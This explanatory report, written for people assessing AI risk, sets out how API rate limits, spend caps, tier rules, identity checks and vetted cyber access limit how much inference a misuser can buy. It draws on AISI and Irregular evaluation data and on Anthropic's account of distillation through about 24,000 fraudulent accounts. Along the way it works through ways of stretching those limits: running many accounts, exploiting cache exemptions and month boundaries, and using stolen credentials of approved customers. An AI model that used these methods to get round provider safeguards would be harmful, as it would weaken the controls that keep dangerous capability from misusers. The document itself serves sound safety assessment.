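# How access conditions limit the inference a misuser can buy: API limits compared with open weights

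## Why does an assessment have to assume how much inference a misuser can buy?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses computing power in two phases. Training produces the model, a file of billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, which happens each time somebody uses it. Providers count and bill inference in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A short answer takes a few hundred tokens. But many people now use models as agents, with software that lets the model run commands, read the results and choose a next step. An agent can use tens of millions of tokens on one task, largely because it rereads the record of its earlier steps at every new one.

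A misuser is a person or group that seeks to cause serious harm with a model's help, for instance by breaking into a company's network. To find out how much a model would help, developers, governments and specialist firms run dangerous capability evaluations, in which they give the model tasks that resemble the harmful work and count how often it succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes an evaluation in which the security firm gave OpenAI's model 226 challenges against real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. OpenAI classes Astra as meeting its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability and strengthened its protections as a result.

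An attempt is one run of the model at a task, from the start to success, failure or cut-off. The evaluator has to set the cut-off, in tokens, steps, hours or dollars, and if the model has not succeeded by then, the attempt counts as a failure. But a misuser can continue the run or start it again for as long as money and access last, so a recorded failure is evidence about real danger only if the evaluator allowed about as much inference as the misuser could get.

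Safety evaluations typically run on less than $100, while a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million, according to *RL for LLMs* by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026). These are round numbers from lecture slides, and a state is at the high end of the range of misusers' budgets. Low budgets matter too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that results at high budgets bear on what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets bear on how many people could do the same thing cheaply. An assessment's assumed budget is the inference budget it assumes a misuser has, and it often goes unstated. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 disclosed no token limit and 57 disclosed no cost cap. An assumed budget also becomes outdated. Brown expects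 that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

### Four ways to reach a model

How much a misuser can buy depends first on how the developer releases the model.

- Under vetted access, the developer picks the organisations that may use the model, or its riskiest functions, and knows who they are.
- Through a public API or subscription, anyone who can open an account uses the model on the provider's computers. (An API, or application programming interface, is the connection over which a customer's software sends text and gets output back.) The provider can slow the account, cap it or close it.
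- With open weights hosted by others, the developer publishes the weights and other companies run the model for paying customers. Each host sets its own limits, and the developer has no say over an account there.
- With downloaded weights, the user copies the file and runs it on hardware they own or rent. No model provider stands between the user and the next token.

### Capability rises with the budget

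Until about the end of 2025, evaluators did not need to worry much about how much inference they allowed a model, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from a mistake, and extra tokens mostly added cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, reports that this is no longer true of the newest models, at least for hacking. Each organisation reran part of its private set of cyber tasks with a far larger allowance than evaluators normally give. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's software condensed the earlier parts of a long run so that the model could keep track of them. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the allowance rose from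 10 million to 50 million tokens.

So a model's capability is better described as a curve, with the budget along the bottom and the success rate up the side, than as a score. AISI's curve was roughly logarithmic:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens per attempt)

Every doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, b, to a model's score. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so b is a little over 5 points. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

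Each further gain takes exponentially more tokens, which eventually limits misuse, but the early doublings are cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. AISI acknowledges that its samples are too small to determine true success rates, that it cannot say exactly how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the software around it, and that all of the tasks are cyber tasks.

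AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect in human working time. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated that the frontier models of the time had a horizon on its cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. At the price of AISI's most expensive run (about $1.20 per million tokens, if that run used its whole allowance), 2.5 million tokens cost about $3. An evaluator who stops at that budget assumes that a misuser will spend no more than about $3 per task.

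The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because the 14-hour figure comes from a curve fitted near the top of what the task set can measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI agents, quotes a post in which AISI reports that success without the 2.5-million cap was too high to calculate a horizon.

A single long task shows this without any curve-fitting. "The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance through password theft to the removal of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models able to carry out the entire attack.

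AISI's explanation is that longer tasks contain more work. Across 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose as a power law of the time a human takes to complete it, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the exponent allows. If the relation holds, a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those may be the ones that matter most in attacks on real organisations.

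McFadyen and colleagues, who work largely at AISI, plot the curves behind these claims. At 50 million tokens, success on 71 capture-the-flag tasks (puzzles in which breaking into a system reveals a hidden string) was still rising for all ten models. They used a lenient test, counting a model as still rising if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, with limits of up to 100 million tokens, three of five models were still rising. The oldest had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, near the top. The paper reuses cyber data that AISI had already collected, so its agreement with the two posts is a check on the analysis, not a second experiment.

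*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) provides independent support. It found that success on Cybench, a public set of offensive security tasks, rose with both dollars and tokens, though very unevenly. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system was still improving at 100 million tokens, but the gains from each tenfold increase in tokens shrank after the system passed its peak rate of improvement.

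### One long attempt or many

A misuser can spend a budget on one long run or divide it among many shorter ones. With repeated runs the arithmetic changes. If one attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

cost per success = c / p

and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Take a model that succeeds 5% of the time at $10 a run. In an evaluation report that looks like a model that mostly fails. A misuser would expect to pay $200 for a success, and $600 buys 60 attempts and a 95% chance of at least one.

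Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded) as a complement to the success rate, because an attacker can often go after many systems, retry without consequence and profit from an occasional hit. The attacker is therefore limited by whether the whole campaign is worth the money. The measure also shows where to stop a single attempt. With a very small token allowance, almost nothing succeeds and each success is expensive. With a very large one, the extra tokens go into runs that have already failed beyond recovery. On their harder tasks, AISI and Irregular both found that cost per success was lowest at an allowance between these extremes, and a sensible misuser would stop each run there and start afresh. This low point also varies between models. At equal token prices, Irregular found Astra's successful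 runs substantially cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

"Inference budget" can refer to either tokens per attempt or tokens per campaign. Tokens per attempt determine how hard a task the model can finish, with logarithmic returns. Tokens per campaign determine how many attempts the misuser gets, and against a supply of similar targets, the expected number of break-ins grows in proportion to them.

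An average success rate of 5% over a set of tasks, though, might mean a 5% chance on each task, or certain success on one task in twenty and no chance on the rest. Retrying helps only in the first case. This is why McFadyen and colleagues separate reach (which tasks a model solves in at least two runs out of five) from reliability (how often it solves those tasks). They find that newer models improve on both, but much less consistently on tokens per solution.

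On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, keeping the total length the same. They counted the ten runs as a success if any one of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | What it tests | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens from which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
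| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | work at a command line | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |

On short question-and-answer tasks, splitting the token budget across many tries helps almost from the start. When each step of a task builds on earlier ones, splitting the budget across ten runs helps only once the total reaches millions of tokens, which gives each run between about half a million and three million. For some of the newest models, splitting the budget on these tasks made results slightly worse. *When Agents Slow Down* finds the same crossover for agents, with longer sessions making better use of tokens up to a point, after which fresh sessions gain more.

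Counting a set of attempts as a success if any one of them succeeded is a generous rule, because someone still has to identify the successful one. A hacker can do this by checking whether the exploit opens the system. For work without an automatic check, METR cites earlier research in which the usual ways of choosing among answers, such as taking the most common one, stopped improving after a few hundred samples. For example, ten medical answers of which one is excellent are less useful to a person who cannot tell which one it is.

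### Where more budget buys nothing

On HealthBench, the scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the 16,000 tokens that evaluators usually allow, and raising the allowance to 10 million added 0.3 points. But ten separate runs raised scores more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark. A misuser who can recognise a good answer can therefore gain from retrying even when a longer single attempt would barely help.

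In software engineering, the gain from using more tokens depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's July post reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The underlying paper reports that going from 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3 points. These results are compatible because much of the rise comes at smaller budgets, and evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro who use the larger of the customary budgets already capture nearly all of it.

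*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for plateaus. It was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its conclusions are the author's own. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and plotted the average of the ten best scores against the tokens used. Every period showed diminishing returns and then a plateau, although on most benchmarks the plateau generally moved to larger budgets over time. This is good evidence against the idea that inference can substitute for everything else, but weaker evidence about any particular model, because he compared different models using different numbers of tokens instead of giving one model more and more. His data also lean towards exam-style questions in science and mathematics, which are quite different from a 20-hour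 network intrusion.

For open weights, the success rate at which a model levels off matters as much as the budget at which it does so. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) tested several smaller open models (Qwen 3.5 in two sizes and Gemma 4 31B) on Terminal-Bench with increasing budgets. They solved many more tasks as the budget grew, but levelled off with a larger share unsolved than the stronger models. Beyond that point, even free inference would not help with the remaining tasks. The same study found that a slower harness, the software that runs the agent, closed most of its gap with a faster one when given more time, so a misuser with crude tools can partly compensate by waiting longer.

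How much extra inference helps seems to depend mostly on the task. AISI thinks it helps where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. That fits most of the results above, but not all. In *Beyond Success Rate*, spending more on investigating a security incident, a defensive task, brought no meaningful improvement, even though the agents had tools to query. None of the seven benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' paper measures how much a model helps with a biological or chemical weapon, where a misuser would presumably wait a long time for laboratory feedback. The case for assuming a large budget is strong in cyber, but almost nothing is known about how performance changes with extra inference in biology.

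If an evaluator has run the model until neither longer attempts nor more attempts improve the score, it makes no difference whether a misuser has ten times the evaluator's budget or a thousand times. If the score is still rising when testing stops, it is a lower bound, and the evaluator needs to estimate how much inference a real misuser could buy.

### What sets the budget

For a model behind an API, two ceilings apply at once:

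API tokens = the smaller of (M − A) / p and u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

M is the misuser's money, A is what it costs to obtain n accounts, and p is the average price per token. Each u is the number of tokens that one account can use before it reaches a cap or the provider bans it. Rate limits (ceilings on tokens per minute), spend caps (ceilings on a customer's monthly spending) and the provider's skill at spotting prohibited use all limit each u. Under vetted access, the sum of the u values may be zero for a stranger. With open weights hosted by others, the sum includes accounts at every host.

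For downloaded weights the accounts disappear:

local tokens = G × r × t, as long as the misuser can pay for G and t

G is the number of GPUs (the processors that run such models), r is the number of tokens each produces per second, and t is the time in seconds. The remaining limit is the cost of hardware and electricity, or of renting the GPUs. However, tokens from different models are not equally useful. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with a tenth of the computing power of larger ones needed about fourteen times as many tokens to reach the same score on a science exam (about 1.6 million, compared with about 111,000). A misuser who moves from a strong API model to a weaker downloadable one can therefore generate more tokens, but needs more of them to reach the same performance.

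The amount of inference a misuser can buy is capped by whichever limit they reach first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misuser has $2,000, each account costs $100 to obtain and can use 200 million tokens before a ban, and tokens cost $1 per million.

| Accounts | Tokens the remaining money buys | Tokens the accounts allow | Tokens available | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 million | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | accounts |
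| 6 | 1,400 million | 1,200 million | 1,200 million | accounts |
| 7 | 1,300 million | 1,400 million | 1,300 million | money |
| 8 | 1,200 million | 1,600 million | 1,200 million | money |

With five accounts, the misuser leaves $500 unspent, so a price rise of a third would not reduce how much inference they can buy. With eight, a stricter ban policy would reduce it only by cutting each account's use by more than a quarter. The misuser can buy the most inference with seven accounts, enough for 26 attempts of 50 million tokens each.

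If the provider bans accounts twice as fast, at 100 million tokens, a misuser who cannot get more than five accounts drops from 20 attempts to 10. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, their chance of at least one success falls from 64% to 40%. A misuser who can buy as many accounts as they like switches from seven accounts to ten and drops only from 26 attempts to 20, which lowers their chance from 74% to 64%. The faster bans therefore reduce the chance of success by more than twice as much when accounts are hard to get.

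## How much can one account use before a published limit stops it?

Anthropic and OpenAI set their limits for a whole customer organisation, which can be a company or a single developer. A misuser who creates more keys or projects inside one organisation therefore gains nothing. Published limits cap both how fast an organisation can use a model and how much it can spend in a month, and both ceilings rise with its usage tier. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed these figures for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's stronger models:

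| Tier | Requests per minute | Uncached input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spend cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2 million | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5 million | 1 million | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10 million | 2 million | $200,000 |

Uncached input is text that the provider has not recently processed for the same customer. New organisations may start in a tier called Evaluation, which has lower limits than Start. Anthropic raises these limits as the organisation builds up a history of use.

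### Limits on speed

A request is one call to the model, and an agent makes one at every step. Start allows 400,000 output tokens and 4,000 requests, an average of 100 tokens per request, so anyone whose requests average more than that (about 75 words) reaches the output limit first. Agents usually write more than that at each step, so the request limit seldom restricts them.

Anthropic enforces these ceilings with a method called a token bucket. The customer's allowance works like a bucket that holds at most B tokens and refills continuously at r tokens per minute. Each call drains it, and when it is empty the customer gets an error and has to wait. The most that anyone can draw in T minutes is

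B + r × T

If the bucket holds one minute's allowance, a Start customer can use up to 800,000 output tokens in the first minute and 400,000 each minute after that. After an hour, the initial full bucket accounts for less than 2% of the total. Because there is no daily reset to wait for, a customer can run at the limit around the clock.

Anthropic also applies a ramp limit, which caps how fast usage can grow. In any minute, an organisation can use a model up to its highest recent per-minute usage plus a set step, until it reaches the ordinary rate limit. This cap falls again after a quiet period. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers, as a rule of thumb, to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes once it reaches 1 million input tokens a minute. At that pace, a customer needs ten increases, or about two and a half hours, to reach 40 million tokens a minute, OpenAI's highest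 standard limit for GPT-6 Astra. A ramp limit can therefore delay a burst by hours, but it barely reduces how much an account can use in a month.

### The monthly cap

When an organisation has spent its cap, Anthropic pauses its access until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit sooner. The time it takes to get there is

minutes to the cap = cap / (tokens per minute × price per token)

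Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. A Start customer producing 400,000 tokens a minute spends $8 a minute and reaches the $500 cap in 62.5 minutes. A Build customer reaches the Build cap in 50 minutes. At Scale, where 2 million tokens a minute cost $40, reaching the cap takes 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. These times count only output. Also sending uncached input at the maximum rate, at $4 per million tokens, halves them.

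Spread evenly over a 30-day month, $500 pays for about 580 output tokens a minute, roughly 1/700 of the rate limit. Even at Scale, the full monthly cap pays for an average of about 12% of the rate limit. For a campaign lasting weeks, the monthly cap is therefore the binding limit at every tier, provided the misuser has enough money to reach it. The rate limit matters only to someone who needs a lot of inference within hours, for instance to attack many systems before their owners install a security update.

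Most current models have separate rate limits, so an organisation can run Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 at full speed at the same time. Both count towards the same monthly cap, so the organisation can spend faster but can't spend more that month. The cap resets each calendar month, so a short campaign that runs across the end of a month can use two months' caps. A Start customer who begins about an hour before the month ends can spend $1,000 in just over two hours.

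### Moving up a tier

As of late November 2026, OpenAI had three paid tiers. It automatically moves an organisation up a tier when the organisation's total purchases of inference credit reach a threshold. The last column below assumes that every token is an output token, at the price of $50 per million listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Tier | Credit purchases needed | Monthly cap | Astra tokens per minute | Shortest time to the cap |
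|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 | 1 million | 10 minutes |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 4 million | 25 minutes |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 40 million | 100 minutes |

The 100-minute figure for Grow is calculated without the ramp limit. If output starts at 1 million tokens a minute and has to grow at the pace OpenAI recommends for input, spending the $200,000 takes about three and a half hours.

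The two lower caps should almost never stop a paying customer. To spend $500 in a month, an organisation has to buy $500 of credit, and that purchase promotes it to Grow. It leaves Build after $100 of purchases, long before it could reach Build's $500 cap. The customer gets the full value of these purchases as inference. For an ordinary account, the only OpenAI spend cap that matters is $200,000 a month, and most misusers would run out of money or lose the account before reaching it. There may be exceptions, because OpenAI advises customers to check their own organisation's limit rather than assume that every account has the same one.

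Anthropic's tiers are harder for a customer to climb deliberately. Anthropic places organisations according to usage history and account standing, and *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says that no deposit or purchase moves them up. They can request higher limits once they are using at least half of their current ones. The cap rises 200-fold from Build to Scale, but Anthropic does not give a spending threshold for that step. A stranger with $10,000 could therefore spend nearly all of it on Astra within a day, but might need months to spend it on Opus 5.5 at $500 or $1,000 a month. More accounts would shorten that wait, if the misuser can get them.

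Both companies used to make customers wait as well as pay. Anthropic required a wait of 7 days after the first purchase for the middle tiers and 14 for the highest, which had a cap of $5,000 a month, according to its documentation from the time of its Claude 3 models. OpenAI's waits ran from 7 to 30 days, according to a copy of its table published by ScriptByAI, a website about AI tools. A waiting period is an obstacle to a misuser because money cannot shorten it and it gives the provider time to notice something wrong. By October 2025, Anthropic's *Rate limits* no longer included waits and listed only deposits of $5 to $400. OpenAI's page for September 2026 had no waits either. Customers then got a cap of $100 a month after paying $5 and a cap of $200,000 after paying $1,000. Within about a month, OpenAI multiplied the entry cap by five and halved the price of the top tier.

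The speed limits loosened even more. In October 2025, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 8,000 output tokens a minute on its Opus models. The Start tier now allows 400,000 on Opus 5.5, the same as the highest standard tier allowed then. OpenAI raised its entry-tier limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute in a single update, according to *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* by the software developer Willison.

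The companies' reasons for setting limits help explain these changes. Anthropic says its limits are meant to mitigate misuse and manage capacity, and that they also reduce accidental overspending and share resources fairly among users. OpenAI lists protection against abuse first, but its example is someone who floods the API with requests to overload it. Its other two reasons are fair access and the load on its servers. Someone who works steadily on a harmful project, far below the rate limit, causes no problem for capacity or fairness. As a provider's computing capacity grows, it has a good reason to raise the limits, even if its models have become more dangerous. Anyone who relies on a published cap in an assessment should therefore record the date of the figure and check the figure again before each release.

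### How many runs a cap buys

The spend cap is in dollars, but an evaluator's budget is usually in tokens, and the conversion depends on the type of token. At Opus 5.5 prices, $500 buys 25 million output tokens, 125 million uncached input tokens, or 2.5 billion cached input tokens, a hundredfold range.

Cached input is cheap because the provider has already done most of the computation. The provider stores the processed record of an agent's earlier steps for a few minutes, or for an hour at a higher price, and charges much less to reuse it. Output can cost up to 100 times as much as cached input, so *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) treats total token counts as insufficient and compares systems by cost.

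Caching also stretches the rate limit, since Anthropic does not count cached tokens towards it. If L is the limit on uncached input and h the share of input that comes from the cache, then

total input per minute = L / (1 − h)

In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and a cache share of 80% can process 10 million a minute. At a cache share of 97%, which is plausible for an agent on a long task, the total would be 67 million. OpenAI mentions no exemption for cached tokens. It estimates a request's tokens from the number of characters, which suggests that reread text counts in full.

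Dividing a spending cap by the measured cost of a run gives a rough number of attempts. AISI's runs, which were capped at 50 million tokens, cost $10 on average. If that average carries over to Opus 5.5, Start's $500 cap buys about 50 attempts a month and Scale's $200,000 cap buys about 20,000. AISI's most expensive run cost just under $60, and at that price $500 buys only eight attempts.

But the assumption is generous. On Opus 5.5, 50 million tokens cost $10 even if all of them are cached input, so a run that used its full allowance and produced any output would cost more. AISI's average includes runs that could end before the limit, and its models were priced differently.

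For a better idea of the full price, consider a hypothetical but reasonable run in which an agent takes 400 steps. At each step, it rereads about 121,000 tokens from the cache, takes in 2,500 tokens of new text (its own last output and the result of its last command) and writes 1,250. The total is about 50 million tokens, of which 97% are cached input, 2% new input and 1% output. The table prices new input at the slightly higher rate that providers charge for storing text in the cache.

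| Model | Cached input, per million | New input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the run | Runs for $500 | Runs for $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $5 | $20 | $24.70 | 20 | about 8,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $10 | $40 | $39.70 | 12 | about 5,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1 | $12.50 | $50 | $86.00 | 5 | about 2,300 |

On Opus 5.5, output is 1% of the tokens but 40% of the bill. An agent that wrote twice as much at each step would cost far more, even though its total token count would hardly change. The estimates are this sensitive for every model, and 50 million tokens could cost anywhere from $10 to $1,000 on the same model. An evaluator should therefore record the cost of each run, or at least the three token counts separately.

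Even with the cautious figure of 20 runs, a misuser whose runs each have a 5% chance of success has a 64% chance of at least one success. With 50 runs, the chance would be 92%. One account in Start, Anthropic's lowest standard tier, can use up its whole month's inference in an afternoon without reaching the rate limit. If each step takes 20 seconds, a run lasts a little over two hours, and 20 simultaneous runs produce 75,000 output tokens a minute, less than a fifth of what Start allows.

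At Scale, the output limit would allow about 530 such agents at a time, and they would spend the $200,000 in about 34 hours. At OpenAI, if cached tokens count towards the limit, a Build customer could run only two of these agents at full speed and a Grow customer about 100. The Grow customer would still spend $200,000 on Astra in about two days, so the spending cap would still be the limit that stops any longer campaign.

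### Batches, subscriptions and negotiated limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits a large set of requests and collects the answers later. This doubles how many tokens a customer can buy under a spend cap. On Opus 5.5, $500 pays for 50 million output tokens, enough for 500 questions with ten answers of 10,000 tokens each, excluding the cost of the questions. Anthropic gives batches separate limits (200,000 requests in the queue at Start) and exempts them from ramp limits. OpenAI limits the input tokens waiting in the queue and stops counting a job's tokens when the job completes. For Astra, that limit is 3 million tokens at Build and 15 billion at Grow.

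Batches are useful to a misuser who wants many independent answers to a question, but they work poorly for an agent, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A 400-step run would need 400 successive batches, which would take nearly 17 days at an hour per batch. Anthropic does not offer the discount on the agents it hosts for customers.

Subscribers instead pay a fixed monthly price, and the provider limits their usage directly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* help page lists Pro, at $100 or $200 a month, among the plans with access to Astra. According to a blog post by the computing vendor Yotta Labs (2026), the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans cap Astra messages by the week or month. A subscriber with a weekly cap cannot use a month's allowance in one afternoon, but waits days instead of weeks after reaching the cap.

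Message caps are hard to convert into an inference budget because messages vary so much in length. At API prices, a 300-token answer from Astra costs 1.5 cents, while one at the API's maximum output of 128,000 tokens costs $6.40. The $200 plan provides more inference than $200 of API use once a subscriber generates more than 4 million output tokens in a month. The weekly cap may or may not allow that, depending on how much the model writes per message. An assessor without access to the provider's usage data would have to find out by running a subscription up to its limit.

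Subscriptions and API accounts have mostly separate allowances. According to Dodo Payments' *OpenAI Billing Explained*, a ChatGPT subscription includes no API usage, and buying API credit does not raise the plan's limits. A misuser who holds both can therefore use both allowances. Anthropic links the two more closely. Its Max, Ultra and Team plans include monthly API credits, and an organisation that links a Team plan moves to at least the Build tier, so that the plan's $500 of credit fits under the spend cap. A small organisation can therefore leave the Start tier without a record of heavy use.

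Customers negotiate limits above the standard tiers. Anthropic's Custom tier has no monthly spend cap. Under OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, enterprise customers can buy capacity in dollars per minute on top of their rate limits, and use beyond the reservation continues at ordinary prices. A reservation of $2 a minute, used continuously, comes to $86,400 over 30 days. Cloud companies that resell the models also favour large customers. In December 2025, one of Microsoft's quotas for batch processing with GPT-5 was 5 billion tokens for enterprise agreements and 50 million for subscriptions paid monthly by credit card.

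A customer has to negotiate these terms with a sales team, which is a considerable obstacle for a lone misuser and a smaller one for a state with a convincing front company. Someone who already works at such a customer, or has stolen its credentials, is subject to the limit that customer negotiated, not the figures in the standard tables. An outside assessor usually cannot look up that limit.

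## How many accounts can a misuser hold, and what does identity verification change?

A spend cap applies to one customer organisation, so it limits a person only if that person can't easily open more organisations. Someone with twenty organisations in Anthropic's Start tier, which has a $500 monthly cap, could spend $10,000 a month. An ordinary OpenAI account soon qualifies for a cap of $200,000, so most misusers would want a second account only to replace a banned one.

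*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) treats the query budget, the total number of API calls an attacker can make, as a property of the attacker. The budget depends on money, the provider's quotas and enforcement, and the attacker's ability to get round them. The paper examines a defence that distorts a model's output so that rivals cannot train on it. It found that whether the defence counted as effective depended on what was assumed about the attacker.

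Account verification, the checks that tie an account to a real person or organisation, can raise the cost of each extra account or limit how many one person may have. The cost matters less than one might expect. If an account costs a dollars to obtain and provides v dollars' worth of inference before it reaches a cap or a ban, then each dollar of inference really costs the misuser

1 + a / v

Suppose an account costs $20 (an invented figure) and provides $500 of inference, a surcharge of 4%. If the provider bans each account after $50 of use, the surcharge rises to 40%, which is annoying but would not stop many people. To get past a firm limit of one account per person, however, the misuser needs other people's identities.

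### What each check ties an account to

An e-mail address ties an account only to a mailbox, and anyone can open several mailboxes. A payment card is somewhat better evidence of identity, since a bank has normally identified the cardholder, but the person entering the number may be someone else.

A phone number costs a little more to obtain. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, people generally don't need one to open an account or use ChatGPT, but they must verify one before generating their first API key, though not for later keys. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* limits each number to three verifications. One phone number can therefore, in principle, support three API accounts with a combined cap of $600,000 a month if all three reach the top standard tier, which is far more than most misusers could spend. The phone limit does more to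 slow the replacement of banned accounts, because OpenAI generally frees a number 30 days after its owner deletes a consumer account, but not if OpenAI had disabled that account for a violation.

A government identity document ties an account to a named person. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the applicant presents an original physical document and, if asked, takes a selfie to match it. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. The limit was looser when OpenAI introduced the check in April 2025. The journalist Singh reported then that one document could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one person could have verified about four a year.

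Business verification ties the account to a registered organisation. OpenAI may ask for the organisation's legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents, and may compare them with public records. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the person verifying an organisation must provide similar details and their own photo ID, which links at least one named person to the organisation.

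These stronger checks do not apply to every customer. OpenAI asks for them before giving access to certain products, models and features, and an applicant who fails keeps their existing access. Anthropic says it is introducing identity and business checks "for a few use cases", which include access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks on the platform. Neither company's help page lists the models that require a document. To find out whether a stranger could use a particular model without one, an assessor would have to open an account and try, then repeat the test after the provider changes its rules.

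### Vetted access to sensitive capabilities

OpenAI's vetted programme for cybersecurity work, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Approved users get fewer refusals on tasks such as finding and testing vulnerabilities, or get models built for that work. An individual needs an eligible paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this check includes a government document. Organisations apply separately, supplying identification and describing their professional use.

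The table follows OpenAI's support page for Daybreak as it stood in mid-November 2026.

| Model | Without Daybreak | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | standard safeguards | fewer refusals | fewer refusals, through the Blue setting |
| GPT-6 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
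| GPT-5.6 Cyber | no access | no access | access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | access only after separate approval |

GPT-6 Cyber customers must also send their requests from an internet address that OpenAI has approved. These requirements still apply to purchases through Amazon's cloud, because OpenAI has to approve each customer.

Vetting mainly changes how useful each token is to a misuser. Someone with a thousand ordinary accounts has plenty of inference on Astra with its standard safeguards but none on GPT-6 Cyber. An assessment of Astra therefore needs at least two assumed budgets, one for the public version and one for the version with fewer refusals. The second budget may be zero for a stranger, but not for a dishonest employee of an approved firm or someone who takes over an approved account. The security key makes such a takeover harder because a stolen password alone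 no longer opens the account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to the existing safeguards.

### What the distillation campaigns show

The best measurements of how many accounts a determined customer can get come from a dispute over distillation, which means training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic treats it as a breach of its terms when a competitor distills Claude, and it does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000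 to DeepSeek.

The average account had only about 670 exchanges. If an exchange is one call to the model, that is too few to complete two of the 400-step agent runs priced earlier. Assuming 2,000 tokens per reply and the later Opus 5.5 price, the average account used about $27 of output. The developers probably wanted so many accounts to get round the regional ban, spread the traffic so that it was less conspicuous, and replace accounts that Anthropic had closed, rather than to get past the monthly cap.

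They got the accounts through commercial services that resell access to Claude and other leading models. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Under the December 2026 Start cap of $500 a month per account, 20,000 accounts could nominally spend up to $10 million a month, though nobody observed spending on that scale. Some of the traffic went through other companies' cloud platforms, which set their own limits.

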